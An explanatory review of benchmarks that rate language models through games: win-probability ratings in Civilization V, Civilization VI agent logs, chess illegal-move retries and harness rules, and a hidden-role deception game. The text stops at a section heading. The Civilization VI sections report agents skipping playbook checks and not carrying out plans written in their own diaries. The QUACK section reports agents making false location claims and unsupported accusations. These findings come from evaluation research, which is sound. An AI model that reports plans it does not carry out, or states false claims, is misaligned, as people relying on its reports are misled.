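CivBench (Chen et al., April 2026) gets more information from each game of Civilization V by estimating, on every turn, each player's chance of winning. It uses a win-probability estimator, a model trained on past games to predict how likely each player is to win from a given position. Sports analysts use similar estimators to follow a match, and the developers of AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays StarCraft II, used one in training.

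### From turns to ratings

Chen and colleagues trained their estimators on 551 games. Language models played in 307 of them, the built-in AI controlled every player in 194, and the other 50 included a deliberately weak agent. Each training example pairs the state of the game on one turn with the eventual winner, so an estimator can learn, for example, that players who are many technologies behind the leader rarely win.

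The estimators use up to 23 measurements of each player's position, including cities, population, income, military strength, votes in the World Congress and the game's own score. All but one of those that use these measurements also receive the share of the game that has passed. For their ratings, Chen and colleagues chose AttentionMLP, a small neural network that compares all eight players at once and gives them chances of winning that add up to 100%.

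Turning these chances into ratings takes four steps.

1. Average each player's chances over the game, weighting each turn by how much of the game has passed. The last turn counts twice as much as the halfway point.
2. Divide each average by that of the strongest player in the same game.
3. Estimate how much each civilization helps or hurts a player's standing, and remove that effect.
4. Fit Bradley–Terry ratings to the adjusted standings, on a scale where the built-in AI has 1500.

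Suppose a player's chances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 at 25%, 50% and 100% of the game, and only these three turns count. The weighted average is

(0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6) / (0.25 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.8 / 1.75 ≈ 0.46

A rival who starts well and then collapses, with chances of winning of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, averages about 0.24. If the first player is the strongest in the game, the rival's standing is 0.24/0.46, or about 53% of the first player's. A record of wins alone would give the rival no credit for its early lead.

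A rating therefore reflects how strong a player's positions were, so a player can have a high rating without winning many games. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will have the better standing in the games they share, even if neither wins.

### How well the estimates hold up

The accuracy of the ratings depends on the estimates, so Chen and colleagues checked the estimators in three ways. First, they tested how well the estimators predicted winners by splitting the games into five groups and having each estimator predict the games in one group after training on the other four.

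One measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the estimator gives a higher chance of winning to a randomly chosen position of a player who went on to win than to one of a player who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect estimator scores 1. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better.

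| Estimator | AUC | Brier score | AUC across game types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every player | 0.500 | 0.109 | 0.500 |
| Game's own score | 0.825 | 0.088 | 0.813 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.085 | 0.828 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.856 | 0.082 | 0.840 |
| AttentionMLP | 0.865 | 0.079 | 0.844 |

For the last column, the researchers separated games with language models from games without them when training and testing. AttentionMLP kept about three quarters of its lead over the game's score in this harder test.

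The neural network is worth using despite its lead of only 0.04 in the main test, because the score predicts wins well only for conquest. A conqueror's score rises with every captured city. Players who win through science, culture or diplomacy often do not lead on score, and the score-based estimator predicts their wins poorly even late in the game. If Chen and colleagues had rated models on score, they would have favoured those that go to war.

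The researchers then checked whether the estimators had learned sensible patterns. In the logistic regression, the strongest sign of a likely loss was being behind the leader in technologies, and the strongest sign of a win was a large share of the total score. Counterintuitively, a larger share of the world's science output slightly lowered the estimated chance of winning. But many of the measurements are correlated, so it is hard to interpret any one of them alone.

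Chen and colleagues tested which measurements AttentionMLP relied on by replacing one group at a time with values from other turns and recording how much worse the predictions became. Growth, score and influence over other players mattered most. Military measurements mattered little, even in games that ended in conquest.

For the third check, they calculated ratings separately from each of their seven estimators. The rankings were very similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.925, where 1 means an identical order. So the ranking does not depend much on the choice of estimator. But all seven estimators were trained on the same games and could share the same errors. A more direct check would be to fit the ratings on some of the games and test whether they predict the winners of the rest.

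### Ratings from 307 games

The study covers seven models released by early 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen-3.5. Each played in two set-ups, one where it read the full report on the game every turn and one where it received summaries of parts of that report. As in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the model set the strategy and the built-in AI moved the units.

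None of the 14 set-ups was reliably better overall than the built-in AI. Four were statistically level with it.

| Set-up | Rating | Chance of a gap this large if equal to the built-in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 with summaries | 1503 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full report | 1497 | 88% |
| Qwen-3.5 with summaries | 1496 | 74% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 with summaries | 1491 | 36% |

The significance levels imply that these results have a margin of error of roughly 15 points for Kimi-K2.5, which played 167 games, and roughly 40 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played 28. Claude could therefore be somewhat better or worse than the built-in AI. It played fewer games because it cost more. Its two set-ups accounted for nearly a quarter of the study's $10,497 in model fees but appeared in only 9% of the games.

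Chen and colleagues' null agent, which picked technologies and policies at random, had a rating of 1339. It should therefore finish ahead of the built-in AI's normal strategy in about 28% of games. All 14 model set-ups did better.

The null agent, which has almost no strategy, is rated only 161 points below the built-in AI, whose strategy volunteers have refined for more than a decade. The gap is probably small because the same program handles the units and cities well in both cases. Matching the built-in AI is a good result for models that received very little advice on how to play.

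### The effect of summaries

The summaries were meant to imitate a cheaper system in which a weaker model condenses information for a stronger one. GPT-OSS-120B read the detailed reports on cities, armies and recent events and wrote briefings on military affairs, the economy and diplomacy. It was instructed to stick to facts and not recommend actions. The playing model could specify what the next briefing should focus on.

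| Model | Games | Full report | Summaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 167 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 76 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

By these ratings, Kimi-K2.5 with summaries should finish ahead of Kimi-K2.5 with the full report in about 60% of games, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with summaries should finish ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full report in only 36%.

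Chen and colleagues considered whether the results depended on how actively each model directed the briefings. Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen-3.5 gave many instructions and benefited, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave many and got worse. MiniMax-M2.5 gave few instructions and changed little. Claude may have already made good use of the details in the full report and lost some of them in the summaries, while Kimi and Qwen may have had trouble picking out what mattered. To test this, researchers could have a stronger model write the summaries and see whether Claude's performance recovers.

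The experiment changed more than the length of the report. Models with summaries also lost some information about other players, including details about spies and the numbers behind diplomatic opinions, and gained the tool for directing the briefings. Any of these changes could have affected the results.

Claude's drop is less certain than Kimi-K2.5's improvement. Both versions of Claude usually played in the same game and pursued the same kind of victory, so one could do well at the other's expense. Claude also never played against Kimi-K2.5, so the reversal in their ranking depends on their results against other players.

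### How the models pursued victory

The game records also show which victory each model was aiming for on every turn. In this study, a game could be won by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy, and several models strongly favoured one of the four.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most extreme preference, aiming for a science victory 65.0% of the time with the full report and 77.6% with summaries. GPT-OSS-120B with summaries spent 51.7% of its time on diplomacy. MiniMax-M2.5 divided most of its time between culture and conquest. Summaries changed some models' preferences, raising the share of time DeepSeek-V3.2 spent on diplomacy from 27.4% to 46.7%.

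Concentrating on one type of victory can be reasonable, because technologies and policies take many turns to bring benefits, but it becomes a problem when conditions in the game favour another route or when rivals are pursuing the same one. In nearly 90% of Claude's 28 games, both of its set-ups were heavily committed to science, though only one player can win.

Most models changed their target two to six times a game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI. They usually did so when their estimated chance of winning was well below 12.5%, the average in an eight-player game. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that the models react to trouble more than they plan ahead.

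Part of this pattern may come from using 12.5% as the comparison. When one player has a 50% chance of winning, the other seven average about 7%, so most players spend much of the game below 12.5%. Even changes made at random times would often look like reactions to losing. It would be fairer to compare the model's chances on turns when it changed its target with its chances on turns when it kept it. Replaying saved games, as Chen and colleagues suggest, could also help show whether the changes improved the model's position, because researchers could continue from the same turn with and without a change of plan.

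The order in which a model moves between targets seems to be a stable trait. The pattern of changes had an average correlation of 0.76 between a model's two set-ups, but only 0.07 between different models. Summaries changed how well some models played and how much time they gave each target, but had less effect on which target a model switched to when it abandoned a plan.

The researchers also calculated separate ratings for each kind of victory and concluded that models do not always pursue the kind they are best at. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, mostly chose culture but seemed strongest when it pursued diplomacy. However, the paper gives the model's diplomacy rating as 1713 in one place and 1659.7 in another, and the higher figure is based on only 15 games, so neither is reliable.

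Other ratings of this kind also need caution. Kimi-K2.5 with summaries was rated 1612 for conquest, well above the built-in AI, from 17 games. With 14 set-ups and four kinds of victory, there are up to 56 such ratings, and a few would probably look impressive by chance. The models also chose when to pursue conquest. If Kimi-K2.5 did so mainly when it had a strong army and weak neighbours, its rating reflects those favourable conditions as well as its skill.

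### Where the method can go wrong

The estimators use data from one turn at a time, so they can't distinguish an army about to capture a capital from one of the same size retreating after a failed attack. Chen and colleagues think this may be one reason the military measurements contributed so little. An estimator that used data from several consecutive turns might detect a successful campaign sooner.

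The snapshot also leaves out some direct signs of an approaching victory. The 23 measurements include technologies, tourism and World Congress votes, but not completed spaceship parts, even though the benchmark records progress towards each type of victory separately. A player that is close to finishing a spaceship may therefore look weaker than it is.

In 146 of the 551 games (26.5%), the player with the best estimated standing did not win, even though the estimates gave extra weight to the final turns. Chen and colleagues had to adjust the standings in these games. Choosing one of the eight players at random would be wrong 87.5% of the time, so the estimates still carry a lot of information, but their errors matter because they are meant to replace a record of wins. Removing the adjustment left the top ten places in the ranking unchanged and switched only a few neighbours below them.

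The number of training games also matters because all the turns in a game share one winner. Hundreds of turns from one game therefore provide much less information than hundreds of separate games. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured this effect in a simplified version of American football where they could calculate the true chances of winning. In 4,101 simulated games, the shared outcomes cut the effective amount of data in half. The estimator's ranges had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true chance 90% of the time.

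Brill and colleagues' football game had only three measurements, and they had more than seven times as many games as Chen and colleagues. The estimate for any single turn of Civilization V is therefore probably much less certain than theirs. Averaging over many turns and games removes some of this error. But if the estimator consistently undervalues a particular strategy, a model that favours that strategy will be underrated in every game, and averaging will not correct this. Brill and colleagues also found that errors were worst early in the game, which supports giving later turns more weight.

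The ratings took many games to settle. Chen and colleagues recalculated each set-up's rating as they added its games one at a time. Qwen-3.5 with the full report started near 1550, fell to about 1450 after 20 games, and ended near 1425 after 50 to 60. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that it was better than the built-in AI. Kimi-K2.5 with the full report also needed 50 to 60 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full report seemed to settle within 20 games, but it played only 28, too few to rule out a later shift like Qwen's.

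### Checking estimates by replaying games

A real game has one outcome, so it cannot show whether a player's chance on turn 100 was really 30%. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by continuing the same saved position many times. They ran eight games of Freeciv to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times with different random events. If something happens in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, its chance is 30%, give or take about 3 percentage points.

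Applying this method to Civilization V would take a lot of computing time. Chen and colleagues estimate that each game occupies four processor cores for about 24 hours. Continuing one early position 1,000 times would therefore take close to 96,000 core-hours, nearly twice as much as all 551 games in their study. But even a few dozen continuations of selected positions would show whether the estimator is badly wrong about, for example, players close to a science victory.

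*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* used only eight continuations per position in Freeciv, with the built-in AI playing them to the end. In 26% of the pairs it compared, the position with the higher score led to the worse final result. This happened in 55% of pairs from the first tenth of the game and 8% from the last tenth, which is another reason to give early turns less weight.

These pairs are a demanding test for an estimator. The researchers trained a small language model to compare two positions directly, and it chose correctly in 77.5% of the pairs where the score was misleading. A version trained to estimate the value of each position separately chose correctly in 52%, no better than chance. AttentionMLP is quite different from that version because it compares players within a game and predicts who will win. But an estimator can have a high AUC overall and still fail when the score is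 misleading, so AttentionMLP's AUC for those positions alone would be useful to know.

### Newer models as forecasters

The CivBench ratings do not cover models from the second half of 2026. Several newer models have taken related tests in Freeciv, where they forecast games between AI players or judge positions instead of playing. These tests cover part of the same ability, because a player who cannot tell which position is better will have trouble choosing a strategy.

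The results are poor so far. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, five OpenAI models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra judged only 26% to 34% of the misleading pairs correctly, but around 80% of ordinary pairs, which suggests that they relied heavily on the visible score. Warning them that the score could mislead raised their accuracy on the misleading pairs only to between 32% and 38%. If about 26% of all pairs are misleading, these models would be right at most 70% of the time overall, while always choosing the position with the higher score would be right 74% of the time.

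Lee and colleagues asked 24 models to estimate the chances of events in their Freeciv games. On questions where the true chance was between 5% and 95%, no model did better than a simple average from similar questions about other games. The best model's average squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.074 for the simple average. Some error was unavoidable because the models read only a written report, while the continuations of each game started from its complete state. The researchers also requested the lowest available reasoning setting, and the models might do better with more reasoning.

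*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allowed more reasoning and tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its questions cover who will lead on score, how aggressive each civilization is, and what would happen if someone changed the game, for example by adding money to a player's treasury. The last kind matters most for planning, because a player has to predict the effects of its own decisions.

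The models often predicted the direction of such an effect correctly but misjudged its size. When given information about all the civilizations, nine of the 11 models did clearly worse than a baseline that assumed the change would have no effect. They also changed their forecasts about as much for trivial edits as for important ones.

Better information about the game improved the models' results. The best model on its own achieved 29% of what Li and colleagues estimate is possible, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51% with tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other games. Much of the models' weakness therefore seems to come from not knowing how Freeciv usually unfolds, which a win-probability estimator learns from past games.

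## What game logs show about following instructions

A game log is the full record of what an agent saw, wrote, requested and did. Researchers can use it to compare the agent's behaviour with its instructions, which range from general advice on strategy to the required format of a chess move. The log can also show whether the agent looked at its rivals or carried out its own plans. Win-probability estimates can't show this, though they can show when the agent fell behind.

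### CivBench for Civilization VI

Andrews and colleagues designed their CivBench around such comparisons. It is unrelated to the Civilization V benchmark by Chen and colleagues. The Civilization VI harness gives an agent 76 tools. Of these, 27 return information about the game, and most of the others give orders, such as moving a unit or proposing a trade.

The agent receives almost no information that it doesn't request. For example, a list of its units includes nearby threats but not whether a rival is about to win. A human player sees much of this on the screen without having to request it. Ordinary code generates the replies to the agent's requests, so the same request in the same position always returns the same text. The log can therefore show whether missing information was unavailable to the agent or never requested.

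Liam Wilkinson, one of the benchmark's creators, describes an extreme case in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, a post from June 2026. An agent led in trade, had allies on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory, but for about a hundred turns it did not notice that French culture was spreading into every city. By the time it noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop France. This is an anecdote, and the game may not be among the 23 in the study.

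Every agent in the study received the same playbook of more than 200 lines, which the researchers had refined over ten games. It warns agents that they know only what they query. It recommends that every 20 turns they check diplomacy, the spread of religions, and every civilization's progress towards all six kinds of victory. It sets targets for founding cities and exploring the map, and it requires a diary entry each turn with concrete plans for the next five to ten turns.

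Most of the playbook is advice. An earlier version ordered agents to spend any gold above 500 before ending the turn, while the version in the study says that gold above that amount is "usually better deployed". The researchers softened the wording to let the agents behave more naturally, but this also makes it harder to tell when an agent has disobeyed.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 played the 23 games in April 2026 against Civilization VI's built-in AI. Nineteen games used an ordinary single-continent map. The other four used a snowflake-shaped map, and only a military victory counted. A game was valid only if it reached a natural end or the turn limit and left a complete log, so the results would leave out any game in which an agent stalled halfway.

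The agents won only three games, all through science on the ordinary map, which is too few to distinguish the models. Final scores relative to the winner's did not distinguish them either. Of 13 other measures, the models differed most clearly in how much of the map they had explored by turn 100, but with so few games, one of the 13 could stand out by chance.

### How often the agents checked on their rivals

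The monitoring rate is the share of an agent's tool calls that it spends on the wider state of the game:

monitoring rate = strategic monitoring calls / all calls except housekeeping

The rate is the share of an agent's calls, excluding housekeeping calls such as ending the turn, that check on diplomacy, victory progress and the like. An agent that makes 60 of these checks in 4,000 non-housekeeping calls has a rate of 1.5%. The four models had rates between 0.96% and 2.13%.

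These low rates don't show that the agents neglected the playbook. An agent that made all three recommended checks every 20 turns would make only 45 checks in a 300-turn game, or about 1.1% of 4,000 calls.

The checks on victory progress are more informative. The playbook's schedule implies 15 of them in 300 turns, but the models averaged between 3.7 and 10.0 per game, or one every 30 to 75 turns. The overall monitoring rate also did not rise towards the end of the game, when a rival is most likely to be close to winning.

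The agents did better on other parts of the playbook. It sets a target of four or five cities by turn 100. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each averaged 4.67, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.00 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 3.00. The agents may have done better here because every overview of the empire shows the number of cities, whereas an agent has to remember to request victory progress. They might also have founded those cities without any advice, since early expansion is standard in Civilization.

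Andrews and colleagues then examined the defeats. They called a defeat detectable if a check on victory progress would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the game ended.

| Model | Detectable defeats | No check in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

All 20 defeats were detectable. An agent that checked every 20 turns would have looked at least once in the last 20, so in all eight misses the agent had departed from the playbook. Some of these agents may still have known about the threat, because an agent that saw it 25 turns before the end and never looked again counts as having missed it. An agent that first looked two turns before the end doesn't count as a miss, although by then it was probably too late.

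Infrequent checking would also produce about eight misses. An agent that checks every 30 turns will miss a given 20-turn period a third of the time, and one that checks every 75 turns will miss it 73% of the time. The agents checked too rarely throughout the game, so they don't seem to have been unusually careless at the end.

The study also does not show that checking more often would have led to wins. Twenty turns may be too few to stop a rival who has nearly finished a spaceship, and every check takes time and uses up some of the model's context. Researchers could test this directly by supplying victory progress automatically in half of the games and comparing the results.

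### Whether agents carried out their own plans

The diary makes another comparison possible, between what an agent planned and what it did. Andrews and colleagues extracted specific commitments from the planning part of the diary and checked the log to see whether the agent had fulfilled them within ten turns:

follow-through = (executed + ½ × partly executed) / all commitments

Suppose an agent writes that it will kill a barbarian, found a city, build walls in two cities and check victory progress. Ten turns later it has killed the barbarian, founded the city and built walls in one city, but not checked victory progress. Its follow-through is (2 + 0.5)/4, or 62.5%. The researchers call this measure the Reflection–Action Gap, although a higher score means a smaller gap.

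They also calculated it for five and 20 turns.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| All three | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

Lateness explains only a small part of the shortfall. Extending the limit from five to ten turns raised the combined score by 17 points, but extending it to 20 turns added only another six. After 20 turns, the agents had not carried out 27.5% of their commitments and had only partly carried out another 18.3%. The unfulfilled commitments included "Found second city" and "Check victory progress".

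A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted and labelled the commitments. One researcher independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model on 92. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement), so the labels seem reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score, even though the labelling model comes from the same company and might have favoured it.

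The sample is a bigger weakness. The researchers chose 35 diary entries from the early, middle and late parts of 14 games. One contained no plans, and their software could not read the labelling model's answers for seven others. This left 142 commitments from 27 entries in 13 games, whereas the agents wrote thousands of entries. The researchers did not choose their sample at random, so the scores may not hold for whole games.

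The differences between models are even less certain. The percentages fit totals of 55 commitments for Claude, 68 for GPT-5.4 and only 19 for Gemini, so Gemini's score could easily be off by 20 points. The published confidence intervals already overlap. They are probably also too narrow, because they treat every commitment as independent even though one surprise attack can upset all the plans in a diary entry.

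An agent may also have good reasons to abandon a plan. If an army appears at the border, an agent that cancels a granary to train soldiers may be playing well, but its follow-through score falls. Losing a settler is also a good reason not to found a city. But a change of circumstances rarely justifies skipping a check of victory progress, which takes one request and uses no resources in the game. Scoring such checks separately from commitments that use game resources would show how much of the shortfall sensible replanning could explain.

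The playbook also required agents to write plans every turn, so they may have listed more than they would have made on their own.

Finally, the study has no baseline. Andrews and colleagues did not test a scripted agent with the same tools, and they have no comparable diaries from human players. A good human player might carry out nearly all of their plans or only 60%, so it's hard to judge whether 57.7% is poor.

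### Missing ability or departure from guidance

Andrews and colleagues interpret both results as failures to follow guidance rather than missing abilities. The agents had a tool for checking victory progress, the playbook specified when to use it, and they used it successfully at other times. Some planned to use it and then did not.

This argument is convincing about knowledge and tools, but it leaves at least two explanations open. An agent may have considered a check and decided it was not worth the effort, which the advisory wording allowed. Or it may have forgotten. A model that can explain why the check matters may still be unable to remember to do it every 20 turns, with hundreds of other requests in between and nothing to prompt it.

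Having the harness print a one-line reminder every 20 turns could help separate these explanations. If the agents then checked on schedule, forgetting would be the more likely cause. If they ignored the reminder, they probably did not think the check was worthwhile. Andrews and colleagues suggest scheduled checks and a running list of commitments as possible remedies, but have not tested either.

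SAGA, the Freeciv agent from an earlier section, scored lower when the researchers removed its regular goal-setting. This is indirect evidence that prompting from the harness may help agents stick to their plans, although the test removed the goals as well as the schedule.

### Illegal moves in chess

In chess, the instructions to check are much simpler. For the chess games on Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give the model the position and all earlier moves, but no list of legal moves, and tell it to answer with one legal move in standard notation. If the answer is illegal or badly formatted, the model has to try again.

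The number of retries per game varied widely among models current in February 2026. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 against every opponent, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and o3 needed roughly 0.5 to 1.7 in some match-ups. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten.

One common illegal move was leaving the king in check. Models also needed more retries against stronger opponents, who probably give check more often and create harder positions. The number of illegal moves therefore partly reflects how difficult the model's positions are.

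Most retries came late in the game, possibly because the models had memorized the standard openings. Retries were still most common in the middle and late parts of the game when games started from 20 popular openings. But these openings are also common in published games, so the models may have memorized them too, and the result does little to test the explanation. Starting from unusual positions would be a better test.

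It is also unclear whether an illegal move is a failure to follow instructions. The prompt requires a legal move, but a model may break that rule because it has lost track of the pieces rather than because it ignored the instruction.

### LLM Chess

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the two by letting models look up the legal moves. On each turn, a model could request the board, request the legal moves or make a move. It lost the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid answer, or if it took ten steps without moving. The opponent chose its moves at random, so a model needed very little skill to avoid losing.

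The study appeared in December 2025 and mostly covers models from early 2025 or earlier. It compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with other models. Each model played 30 games.

| How the game ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model broke the instructions and lost | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Random player gave checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
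| Model gave checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |

Nearly all of the defeats came from failures to follow instructions, since the random player hardly ever won by playing chess. The averages understate the problem by excluding another 35 models that scored zero because they broke the instructions in every game.

Kolasani and colleagues also found that about 62% of mistakes were answers with no recognisable action, and about 38% were illegal moves. Some models chose an illegal move even when given a list of legal ones. The poorest performers were therefore often failing to follow the format before the quality of their chess could matter.

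Changes to the harness support this interpretation. When the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move, o4-mini's score on its low reasoning setting rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, counting a draw as half a win. Grok 3 Mini's score on the same setting rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. The models could already request this information before the change, so the gain, especially o4-mini's, probably came from having fewer steps to manage. Civilization VI presents a similar difficulty, because the agent must request information about victory progress.

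Pairing a model with one that reliably used the right format helped even more. On its own, DeepSeek-R1 finished only 62.4% of its games and scored 32.3%. When the researchers had a model from the GPT-4.1 family read its suggestions, along with some from GPT-4.1 mini, and give the final answer, the combined system finished every game and scored 62.9%. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. Teams made up only of models without special reasoning training won no games, so the improvement seems to come from chess skill that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini already had but often failed to express in a usable form.

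Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. According to the project's notes, *llm chess*, the strongest reasoning models of 2025 did so well against the random player that the researchers had to add a chess engine as an opponent. The public leaderboard, *LLM Chess*, still plots how much of a game each model completes separately from how often it wins. This is sensible because a single score can't show whether a model chose poor moves or failed to follow the instructions for answering.

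The problem has not gone away entirely. After an outside audit in October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, changed the harness for its Chess Puzzles benchmark. The new version prompts a model to continue if it stops before submitting a move, shows it how much text it has left, and gives it a tool for submitting its answer.

### What a failed answer costs

Every harness needs a rule for answers that it cannot use, and the rule affects the score.

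| Test | What happens after repeated failures | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Game Arena chess | The fourth failure on one move loses the game | Same as being checkmated |
| Game Arena poker | The second illegal action in a row becomes a check, or a fold if there is a bet to answer | Nothing directly after a check, but a fold gives up the pot |
| Game Arena Werewolf | The player loses the turn | Weakens the whole team |
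| LLM Chess | Three failures in a row, or ten steps without a move, lose the game | Same as being checkmated |

The number of attempts allowed per move can matter more than the penalty for running out. Suppose a chess model makes 60 moves in a game and one in seven of its attempts fails, regardless of what happened before. It will need about ten retries per game, like the weakest models on Game Arena. It will forfeit about 2.5% of its games if it gets four attempts per move, about 71% if it gets two, and nearly all of them if it gets one. Its rating would fall sharply under the stricter rules, even though it plays equally well in all three cases.

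A model that misreads a position once will probably misread it again, so four failures in a row are more common than this calculation suggests. But the example still shows why ratings from two chess benchmarks with different retry rules are not comparable. Generous retries can also hide unreliability, because a model that needs ten retries to win a game gets the same credit as one that needs none.

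In poker, the effect of a forced action depends on when it happens. Game Arena measures poker results in big blinds (the larger of the two mandatory bets) won per 100 hands. If a model is forced to fold a hand worth ten big blinds on average once in every 1,000 hands, its result drops by one big blind per 100 hands. A forced check may not lower the result. The final figure does not distinguish forced folds from cautious play, so researchers would have to look for them in the log.

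The effect of a lost turn is harder to measure in Werewolf. A Villager who misses one speech may do little harm, but the Seer has only two or three nights in a typical game, so losing one removes much of what the role can contribute. One model's unreadable answer can also lose the game for the other five villagers, including those running on different models.

The Game Arena harness accepts slightly malformed answers to avoid this. If the record of a game grows too long for a model to read, the harness keeps only the latest 75%. A player might then seem to have a poor memory because the harness has removed the first day's discussion from its prompt.

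Kolasani and colleagues excluded games that timed out from the results against the random player but, according to their description, counted them as losses against the chess engine. But o4-mini's published score of 61.1% on its high setting against the engine's weakest level covers only 27 of 33 games and leaves out the six that timed out. Counting those six as losses would lower the score to 50.0%, a difference of about 78 Elo points.

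Some failures do not appear in the reported results. In *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025) report results for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tried Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B but dropped both because the models could not play the game properly, so the win rates leave out half of the models they tried. Llama-3.3-70B later completed 20 games in Mittal's ten-player version of Werewolf, so its earlier failure may have been due as much to the harness as to the model.

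### Stating the goal

A model can also follow its instructions and still get a low score if they don't specify a goal. This is why the Game Arena chess prompt includes the sentence "Play your strongest move". Without it, a model might play gently, because chatbots spend most of their time helping people, and a person who suggests a game of chess often doesn't want to lose badly.

Poker leaves more room for misunderstanding. The prompt, which the researchers wrote with advice from professional players, tells the model to maximise its expected winnings. Without that instruction, a model might protect its chips by avoiding risky bets, even those that would pay off on average.

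Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues present these sentences as design choices, not experimental results, but other evidence suggests that such wording matters. In the Diplomacy study by Duffy and colleagues, the same model won far more often when its instructions encouraged attacking. A low score under a vague prompt may therefore reflect a different goal more than a lack of skill.

The poker prompt states the goal and also explains how to reach it. It tells models to start from a game-theoretically optimal strategy, one that opponents can't exploit, and to depart from it when an opponent shows a weakness. This helps a model that would not have thought of the approach, so the results partly measure how well models apply expert advice. The chess prompt gives no strategic advice beyond telling the model to reason step by step.

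The prompt in LLM Chess describes the model as a professional chess player and lists the available actions, but it does not state that the goal is to win. Some of the draws against the random player might come from models that made legal moves without trying to win. Weak chess is probably the main reason, however. GPT-4.1 mini made a serious blunder on 31.3% of its moves, and a clearer goal would not have helped it recognize blunders.

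## Checking what players say against what they know

Hidden-role game software records every role and move, so researchers can check whether a player who claims to have been in a certain room was there. They can therefore assess whether players' statements are true separately from whether the players win.

### Claims about rooms and suspects

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, May 2026) presents a game built for checking what players say against what they know. The game resembles Among Us, in which a hidden killer moves among a crew. Six agents walk around a ship with ten rooms. Five are Geese, who each have five tasks in particular rooms. The sixth is the Duck, who pretends to do tasks and can kill a Goose in the same room. Players see only the room they are in, as a picture and as text.

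When someone reports a body or rings the emergency bell, the survivors speak in turn and vote on whom to eject. The Geese win by ejecting the Duck, finishing every task or surviving until time runs out. The Duck wins when only one Goose is left.

The researchers measure play in three tiers. The first covers outcomes, such as wins and the share of ejections that removed the Duck. The second covers behaviour, such as how often Geese voted for the Duck and how often the Duck used a chance to kill. The third covers what players said in meetings.

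GPT-5.5 first splits each speech into separate claims about where someone was, what someone was doing, and whom the speaker saw, suspects or trusts. Ordinary code then reconstructs each player's route from the log and compares the claims with it. Claims that the log cannot settle do not count. A person checked 200 claims and found one mistake. In a separate sample of 20 speeches, GPT-5.5 found 220 of the 223 claims.

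Three models played 270 games, 30 for each combination of Goose model and Duck model.

| Model playing the Geese | Games won | False claims about locations and sightings | Accusations without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 won most often, but about one in six of its claims about locations was false. Geese have little reason to lie, so most of these are probably memory errors. In one game, a GPT-5.5 Goose said it had seen Diana alive at a time when she was already dead.

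The figure for accusations is harder to interpret. An accusation counts as supported if the accuser had some first-hand evidence, or if another player had already named the same suspect in that meeting. Repeating someone else's suspicion is therefore supported, while working out a new suspect from other players' stories is not. For example, one Goose, who had seen nobody, suspected Bob because of the routes and times that players had described. Yuan and colleagues count this as unsupported, although it could be sound reasoning.

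The rates also depend on which model extracts the claims. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the extractor for the same 30 games, the rate of false location claims rose from 12.4% to 21.4%. That change is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the table. The rate of unsupported accusations changed less, falling from 10.9% to 9.5%.

### Inability, reluctance or a poor fit

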